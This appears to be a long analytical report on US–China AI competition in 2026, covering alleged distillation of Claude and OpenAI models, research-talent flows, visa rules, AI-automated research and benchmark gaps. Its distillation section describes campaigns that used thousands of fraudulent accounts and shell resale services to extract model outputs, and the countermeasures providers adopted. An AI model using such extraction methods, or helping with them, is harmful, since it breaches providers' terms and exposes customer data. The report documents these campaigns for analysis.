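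Developers everywhere use distillation. Companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small, openly published example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

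According to the Reuters article, distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model's developer still needs a good base model and the chips to train it. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their contracts. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the accusations mainly concern breaches of those contracts, which no court has ruled on.

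### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000, but it used some of them to ask Claude for acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

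The number of alleged exchanges grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
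| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which it says ran a resale service through a shell company. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, exposing those customers' data.

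Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are far more than the millions of examples that ARI thinks fine-tuning requires. But Anthropic's counts include exchanges with other purposes. By its own account, Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research.

In April the US government accused China of stealing AI secrets on an industrial scale, according to Axios (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.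 Three weeks later OpenAI accused Moonshot too, according to Ruberry (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 copies an existing model and credits its new design. China's foreign ministry said that Chinese AI progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). The commerce ministry responded more combatively to the September advisory. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if it punished Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry had said in July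 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that, in talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

The campaigns probably took place. Anthropic says it traced them through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, and that one set of accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it hasn't published the logs, and it has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls. In its replies, the Chinese government has mostly defended the technique in general without answering the detailed charges.

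It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers said in July there was no evidence for the charge against K3. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. That may point to distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many conversations with Claude on the public web. Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaigns targeted its Opus models and doesn't connect Moonshot with Fable, so it doesn't confirm Kratsios's charge.

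李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of K3's American critics, conceded that distillation alone couldn't explain K3's performance. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people who know Chinese developers told Reuters it is one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better, although distillation may matter a great deal for particular skills such as programming.

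### Whether a lead in data can last

A lead in data is harder to keep than a lead in chips, because a model's answers reveal part of what its developer paid to teach it. If an American company spends $100 million on expert solutions and training environments, a competitor can ask the finished model a million questions at 10 cents each, for $100,000, and get some of the same benefit by training on the answers.

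Developers can protect their best models from distillation by keeping them off the market. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the public can't use, but withholding them costs it sales. It has also changed Claude to show only summaries of its reasoning, and early evidence suggested that its newer safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK. The same article repeats anonymous reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's models. If that is true, one company's defences mostly push distillers to the least protected model of similar quality.

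Distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead, since a student model mostly learns what its teacher already knows. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on it could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. According to Axios, Kratsios has argued that distilled abilities may not last as detection improves.

Knowledge can flow the other way too, and more easily, because the developer of an open-weight model can't ban anyone from running it. China's factory data would be harder to obtain, since competitors can't query a production line as they can a model. But if a Chinese company exported robots trained on that data, competitors could record what the robots do and train their own to imitate them.

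## Researchers and engineers: where they train and work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, finds that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. It also finds that the United States still gains researchers from the rest of the world while China loses them. Both findings are fairly well supported, but they describe only one of the groups of people who build AI.

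### Researchers, engineers and the wider workforce

Elite researchers devise new kinds of model and new ways to train them. Most of these researchers publish, so analysts can count them. Engineers keep clusters of 100,000 chips running, prepare data, recover failed training runs and turn finished models into services for millions of users. They hold much of a company's know-how but seldom write papers, so talent studies mostly miss them.

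The wider technical workforce consists of the programmers, data scientists and technicians who put AI to use in banks, hospitals and factories. China trains many more of these people than the United States does. About two-fifths of its university students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly twice the American share, according to an Economist analysis that La Nación published in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

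Counts of AI researchers beyond the elite vary widely. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* reports that the AI Index lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. But zhangxinyue (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, cites a count of 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, which would have put China second on that list. The data firm Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The AI Index probably misses many people in China, so its ranking is weak evidence of whether the United States or China has more.

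### The Carnegie count

The Carnegie study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang covers researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in machine learning. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of those authors from first degree to current employer. They treat the country of the first degree as the researcher's origin. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who now work there.

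| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors traced, out of all authors | 3,153 of 9,617 | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 13% |
| Chinese retention rate | 57% | 69% |
| American retention rate | about 90% | 89% |
| Net gain or loss, United States | about +840 | +2,145 |
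| Net gain or loss, China | about −610 | −1,729 |

The net figures for 2022 are calculated from the study's shares and the absolute numbers in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. Google led the list of workplaces in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University lead it now. Five of the top ten are Chinese universities, up from two.

The US net gain of 2,145 is the number of authors who work in the United States (about 3,514) minus the number who took their first degree there (1,369). It reflects moves made in any year, not just 2025, so someone who left Beijing for California in 1998 still counts towards it. China's net loss of 1,729 is the difference between the 5,903 authors who took their first degree there and the roughly 4,174 who work there.

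China trains so many researchers that it can lose nearly a third of them and still employ more than any other country. The United States trains fewer, keeps almost all of them and attracts many from abroad. About 34% of authors working in the United States took their first degree there, compared with 97% of those working in China. For every author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

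America's pull on researchers has weakened. Its net gain of NeurIPS authors fell from 27% to 21% of those traced. The number gained rose from about 840 to 2,145, mainly because the sample more than tripled. The total number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States still rose. If the sample represents the whole conference, it went from about 4,500 in 2022 to 8,800 in 2025, while the number in China went from about 2,600 to 10,400.

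About half of the rise in the share of authors who work in China came from an increase in Chinese-trained authors, and the rest came from higher retention. If retention had stayed at 57%, the increase alone would have raised the share from 27% to about 33%, roughly level with the United States. Ma and Yang think more researchers stay because China's AI industry offers more jobs and because American visas are harder to get, but their data can't separate the two effects.

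### Who stays in America and who goes back

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks how many of one group of Chinese researchers in America later left. In a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, exactly 100 had a first degree from China and studied or worked at an American institution at the time. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the 87% could be off by about seven points either way. Even so, most of the group clearly stayed through six years of worsening relations, travel bans and criminal cases against Chinese-born scientists, many of which collapsed.

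The ten who went back had an outsized influence. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Chinese companies now also attract top staff from American ones. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, left to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA.

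The Economist's analysis suggests that newer cohorts are more willing to return. The newspaper took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with nearly 4,000 authors, and traced the authors' education. Among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 28% had gone back to China, compared with 12% in 2019. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings because they followed people already established in America in 2019, while The Economist's group includes people who recently finished degrees in any foreign country and faced the job market of the 2020s.

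Young Chinese researchers told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being close to family now outweigh the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. Some still thought America was the better place to do research. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS 2025 to recruit such researchers. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told a reporter that he could work at the frontier in China too, which few would have said ten years earlier.

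Studies of one Chinese company, DeepSeek, give a very different impression. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States returned.

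The update concludes that America has a retention problem, but a sample of DeepSeek authors can't measure how many researchers America keeps. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so nearly everyone who writes its papers is bound to work in China, and the sample leaves out researchers who stayed in America and write papers for other companies. A study of Google's Chinese-born staff would be equally biased in the other direction.

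The DeepSeek data show that a company can reach the frontier with staff who mostly never trained abroad. Ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have worked only in China. Foreign experience still seems to help, since the 80 authors with any American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But a few famous researchers may raise that average, and American universities also admit people who would have done well anyway.

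### The fall in arrivals

The number of AI researchers and developers who move to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals fell from about 55% of their 2017 level to 11% in the last year, which accounts for about half of the total decline.

A fall that sudden may be partly real and partly due to late records. Databases show a researcher's move only once a new paper or profile lists the new employer, which can take a year or more, so the latest year usually looks worse than it does after later updates. A large real drop is plausible, since the American government made entry harder in 2025. Fortune notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it. Any drop will affect Carnegie's figures slowly, because the people who arrived over the past thirty years are still there.

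### How far to trust the counts

The Carnegie study's largest weakness may be how it chose its 10,280 authors. Earlier editions used a much smaller random sample, while the new one uses authors with full, self-written career histories on OpenReview, the website through which researchers submit their papers. AI tools processed these histories and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If American company researchers are less careful than Chinese students about keeping their profiles up to date, China will look stronger than it is.

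The Economist's random sample, a good check on Carnegie's figures, puts 37% of authors at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, a gap of five points against Carnegie's six. The gap is not very precise because co-authors tend to work in the same country, so 4,000 authors from 600 papers give a less precise estimate than 4,000 people picked separately. Its standard error is between 1.3 points, if all the authors were independent, and 3.4, if each paper counted only once. China's lead is therefore likely but modest, and the change since 2022 is much too large for sampling error to explain.

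Students are a bigger problem, because a doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the inventor of a widely used method. According to Digital Science, 47% of China's AI researchers are students, against 30% in the West. If the same proportions held among NeurIPS authors, researchers in China who have finished their studies would make up about 22% of the sample (41 × 0.53) and those in the United States about 24% (34 × 0.70), so China's lead would disappear. But leaving students out would understate China's future research strength, because they will be experienced researchers in five years.

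NeurIPS has also grown so fast that its authors are less of an elite than they were. In 2019 it accepted 1,428 papers, a quarter of the 2025 number. The companies that matter most at the frontier also publish least. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their methods secret, though DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team publish a good deal. China's lead of about 660 authors in Carnegie's sample corresponds to some 1,600 in the whole conference, and the leading American companies may well employ more than 1,600 researchers who hardly ever publish. Chinese companies have such people too, though probably fewer. Ma and Yang accept that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, but say this doesn't change the direction of the result for the two countries.

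The limited data from inside American companies confirm how much they depend on China's universities. Half the researchers on a leaked list of Meta's "superintelligence" team came from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, although that list includes marketing and design staff. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, the same share as have one from America.

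The country of a researcher's first degree is a rough guide to origin. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American, and a Malaysian who studied at Tsinghua counts as Chinese. The error is probably small for China, where few undergraduates are foreign, and larger for the United States. This error would make the United States look better at producing talent and slightly less dependent on foreigners.

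### What a lead in researchers is worth

China has 19% more elite researchers than the United States, if the Carnegie figures are taken at face value. With the 0.8 exponent for labour that Douglas and Verstyuk use, and seven times as much compute in the United States, China would need about 64% more researchers to match American output. If it has only 19% more, American output is still about 29% higher. If research requires researchers and chips in fixed proportions and chips are scarce, the extra researchers add nothing.

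The Economist projects that, if the trend of the past decade continues, China will have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028. But the trend can't continue in the same way for long. If the world's researchers came from the same countries in the same proportions as now, China would reach that ratio only by raising the share of its researchers it keeps from 69% to about 85%, close to the American rate, with all the additional people coming out of American jobs. More Chinese graduates could make up part of the difference. A two-to-one ratio by 2028 looks too high, but China's lead looks likely to grow.

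### American visas and research money

The oldest American measure that still matters is a presidential proclamation from May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have links to Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian research and the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. A student who took a first degree at a university with defence laboratories can lose the chance of an American doctorate without having done any military work. Most Chinese researchers who settled in America first came for a doctorate, so the proclamation closes the usual route for those it bars.

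In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule to limit student visas to four years, The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* reports. Students can currently stay for as long as their course lasts. An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five years or more, so most doctoral students would have to apply for an extension in the middle of their research. A federal court blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, according to Pabian Law (2026).

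The H-1B visa, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners, matters more for engineers. Companies must win places for new workers in an annual lottery, but universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt. In September 2025 the president ordered a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B workers, mostly those outside the country. A federal court in Massachusetts struck the payment down in June 2026. The president extended it anyway until September 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *September 2026 H-1B Changes*, 2026), and a judge in California then blocked it again. The government has appealed in both cases. Meanwhile, officials have begun approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*.

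The administration is also trying another legal route. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 on every petition in the lottery. It would reach further than the presidential payment because it would cover foreigners who already hold American master's degrees and doctorates. The fee would affect jobs in the 2028 fiscal year at the earliest, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*.

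Such a fee would hardly affect the people counted in the talent studies. An H-1B visa initially lasts three years, so the fee comes to about $34,000 a year, which adds 3.4% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million but 17% to the cost of an engineer who earns $200,000. Star researchers can also often avoid the lottery by getting an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability. The fee would therefore most affect start-ups and ordinary engineers, whose numbers nobody tracks well.

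Cuts to research funding reduce the number of doctoral places, because professors who lost their National Science Foundation grants in 2025 take on fewer students. In April 2026 the government dismissed all 22 members of the foundation's governing board. The board's report, published ten days later, found that China had overtaken the United States in total research and development in 2024 (Cobb 2026, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*).

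Suspicion can keep Chinese researchers away as much as formal rules can. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked for records of its researchers' ties to China. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan doubts that the security gain is worth the loss of talent. In a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, he said that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that he finds it hard to imagine losses from theft matching that contribution.

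### China's offers and its travel limits

One Chinese state scheme, the Qiming Plan, tries to bring researchers home with salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. That is a good income for a Chinese professor but far below what a frontier company pays, so the scheme probably matters most to academics. For engineers, the companies matter more. Ma has said in an interview that pay at Chinese AI companies is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. Several AI and chip firms have also begun to give staff shares to keep them.

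Beijing also makes it harder for AI workers to leave China. Government agencies now require some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before they travel abroad (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, May 2026). Such limits had long applied to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. Officials now choose people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank. The exit rules that took effect in September cover engineers as well as founders, according to Prior's *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (2026).

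These limits could work against the recruitment schemes. A Chinese researcher at Stanford who is thinking of going home for a few years now has to consider that he may not be able to return to the US, and a student in Beijing with global ambitions has a reason to leave before he becomes important enough to be put on a list. The limits would also make Chinese retention look better than it is, because the rate counts people who want to leave but can't along with those who are happy to stay.

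### What cannot show in the data yet

Nearly all of these measures are too recent to explain the 2025 figures. The researchers covered by the Carnegie study submitted their papers in spring 2025, and most of those who went abroad had done so years earlier.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | When it could show in counts of authors |
|---|---|---|
| US bar on some Chinese graduate students | In force since June 2020 | Already, mixed with the effects of the pandemic |
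| Cancelled US research grants | Congress kept most of the budget, but many projects ended | From about 2027, when smaller groups of doctoral students start to publish |
| $100,000 H-1B payment | Blocked, appeals pending | Perhaps slightly from 2026 |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed | 2028 or later |
| Four-year limit on student visas | Blocked | Not unless the government wins in court |
| Chinese approval for travel by AI staff | Spreading since early 2026 | From 2026, as higher retention |
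| Chinese exit rules | In force since 15 September 2026 | From 2027 |

Only the 2020 proclamation has had time to have an effect. Students it kept out in 2020 would have finished their doctorates in 2025 or 2026, and some of them must be among the Chinese authors who "stayed". But the pandemic closed both borders in the same year, and China's AI companies began to offer much better jobs soon afterwards. Separating these causes would require comparing graduates of universities affected by the proclamation with graduates of similar, unaffected universities. If the proclamation matters a great deal, retention should have risen much faster in the first group.

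### When AI does the research

Headcount may matter less as AI systems take over parts of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If the people this freed could all move to the remaining 74% of the work, the same staff would do about 35% more of it (1 / 0.74 = 1.35). That six-month gain would exceed China's 19% lead in elite researchers.

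The estimate is weak because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company has an interest in showing how useful they are. Claude's share of the work is not the same as its share of the progress, because Claude may lead many small tasks while people make the few decisions that determine the results. Supervising Claude also takes time, so the gain in staff time is smaller than 35%.

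Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested one of those decisions, which experiment to run next. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much experimental compute for the same result, making it 2.3 times as efficient. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, when the trend implies they were about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

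This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's estimate because it compares the model with people on the same tasks. But the test has only eight tasks, and the recruited experts were not necessarily the people who direct research at a frontier company. It also does not cover choosing a direction that takes a year to produce results, or keeping a large training run going. The compute saved on experiments does not account for the chips needed to run the model itself.

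The results could help either country. Choosing experiments better helps most when a developer is short of chips, as most Chinese developers are. If a Chinese developer had such a model and its American rivals didn't, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as much experimental compute. But the early gains will probably go to American companies, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and the best American models are still stronger than the Chinese ones. If both sides have the same tool, the ratio between them doesn't change.

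In the longer run, automated research makes a country's supply of research labour depend on its computing power. The United States has roughly seven times as much as China, so it could run about seven times as many automated researchers of equal quality. China's larger supply of graduates would then matter much less at the frontier. But if research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, the number of researchers, human or automated, would matter little.

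People will matter for longer outside the laboratories than inside them. A hospital or a car factory has to rearrange its work before it gains anything from a better model, and that takes staff who know both the work and the software. Daniel Hook, who runs Digital Science, expects China's large, AI-literate workforce to produce many companies. The advantage of having such a workforce could last even if machines come to do most of the research.

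## What China's results on less money show

Chinese companies are spending about a sixth as much on AI as American ones in 2026, but their best models trail the best American models by months. Comparing the two countries is therefore a useful test of how much national AI capacity depends on money. The result depends partly on how one measures the gap between models.

### Votes, test scores and months of lag

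On the website Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A rating system borrowed from chess turns the votes into scores. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put the lead at 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

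The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would shrink to 1.6% even though no votes had changed. The 39-point lead is more informative because it implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100 (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56).

The lead was again 39 points in the week to 22 November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked only 22nd, however, and user votes don't distinguish well between strong models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which led in March, still had the same score as the company's much stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Many users probably ask questions that both can answer well.

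Combined test scores show larger differences between the models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap is a fair proxy for China's position. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models of all kinds trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025.

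The testing firm Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index by replacing the tests, of which there are now nine. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on the index in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A month later Kimi scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Fable 5.2 was a new model, but Kimi's score fell only because the tests had changed.

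The firm's Progress Index is better for comparisons over time. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

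| Measure | Date in 2026 | Leader | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (Stanford HAI) | March | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| Arena votes (IT之家) | 16–22 November | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 points, or 2.6% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, open-weight against closed models (Epoch AI) | January to May | – | – | 8 points, or 4 months |
| Intelligence Index, older tests (Willison) | 23 October | 58 | 55 | 3 points |
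| Intelligence Index, newer tests (Tom's Hardware) | late November | 65 | 47 | 18 points |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December | 368 | 337 | 31 points, or 93 days |

A lag measured in days grows by one every day until the follower releases something better, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. In April, the US standards agency NIST estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. Nearly all the estimates for 2026 fall between three and ten months.

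### What spending alone would predict

Suppose that results depend only on spending, and that the leader's spending doubles every year. A rival that spends a quarter as much, and also doubles its budget each year, reaches the leader's present level in two years. A rival that spends an eighth as much needs three. In general,

lag in years = log(spending ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

With a ratio of 6 to 1 and spending that doubles every year, the predicted lag is 2.6 years, or 31 months. That pace is realistic, since the large American technology companies have roughly doubled their capital expenditure in 2026. New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, and at that pace the predicted lag is still almost two years.

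China spends about 17% as much as the US, but its measured lag is far shorter than that gap would suggest. If spending doubles every year, a rival that spent 84% as much as the leader would be expected to lag by 93 days, and one that spent 56% as much by ten months.

### Shared knowledge and better engineering

Much of the difference disappears if know-how grows as well as spending. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year. If all developers learn the better methods at once, leader and follower can both do 2.5 times as much with the same chips each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 a year (2 from spending × 2.5 from better methods), and a 6-to-1 ratio amounts to a lead of 13 months instead of 31.

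Know-how doesn't spread immediately and completely, which is what that calculation assumes, but a follower learns a great deal just from seeing that something works. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Raschka gives the same figure for R1's lag behind the closed frontier. OpenAI had not published its method, so DeepSeek had to work out its own, which it then made public.

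Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are evidence that Chinese developers also train more efficiently. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and xAI's Grok 3, released a month later, took nearly 90 times as many, yet both scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Grok 3 is an extreme case. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, scored 142 with about eight times R1's compute. Seven months after R1, OpenAI's open-weight model scored 140 with only slightly more compute than R1. The estimates also exclude compute used for experiments.

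Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's gains to growing expertise and to engineers who tune models for Chinese chips, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). If a Chinese developer got twice as much out of each chip as an American one, that would amount to about five months in the calculation above. American developers can copy such methods, so the advantage is unlikely to last unless Chinese engineers keep finding new ones.

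### Rented chips and stronger models' answers

The spending totals leave out compute that China rents abroad. If rented compute supplies a quarter of what China uses, the effective US–China ratio falls from 6:1 to 4.5:1, and the predicted lag falls from 13 months to 11. The average effect is modest, but renting may matter more to particular companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI postponed releases because it could rent fewer advanced chips after Washington tightened its rules.

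Distillation could explain more of the difference now than two years ago because it mostly replaces work in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and post-training now uses a larger share of compute. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

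Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves, but the coming year may offer a rough test. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months. But the limits on rented chips took effect at about the same time, so if the gap did widen, it would be unclear which of the two had mattered.

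### Whether the tests miss part of the gap

Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions are public, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This difference of about four months is the best evidence that commonly cited figures make Chinese models look better than they are.

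Other comparisons give similar results. Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, but tenth on an index of more practical agent work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyberattack skills. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

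The choice of test can determine whether the gap appears to be shrinking or growing. Lea found that the Chinese lag on the LiveBench tests shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October, although only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On the Intelligence Index, the gap grew from 3 points to 18 that autumn. Raschka points out that developers also keep some models private. The leading American developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the true lag is probably closer to eight months than three.

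### What the spending totals include

The 6 to 1 ratio compares two national budgets, each of which covers more than training the best model. The American total includes cloud services, advertising systems, answering the queries of hundreds of millions of users, and at least five separate efforts to build a frontier model. If five companies each spend $10 billion on similar research, none of them ends up with a model built on $50 billion of research.

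If American companies put 10% of their total into research and training and Chinese ones put in 20%, the Americans would outspend the Chinese 3 to 1 on the work that matters for model quality. The predicted lag would then fall from 13 months to about eight, which is close to the stricter measurements. No published accounts separate research from other spending, so these percentages are guesses, but they are plausible because American companies have far more paying customers to serve. China also divides its money among more than 1,100 language models, by Lea's count.

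Salaries add to the uncertainty. Qian estimates that Chinese AI companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do, while Damien Ma of the Carnegie study thinks pay in the two countries is fairly close. DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so low salaries can't fully explain its results.

Shared know-how and the mixed purposes of the spending totals thus explain most of the difference between 31 months and the measured lag. Distillation, rented chips and better engineering may well explain the rest, but the measurements vary too widely to tell how much each contributes.

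### Following and leading

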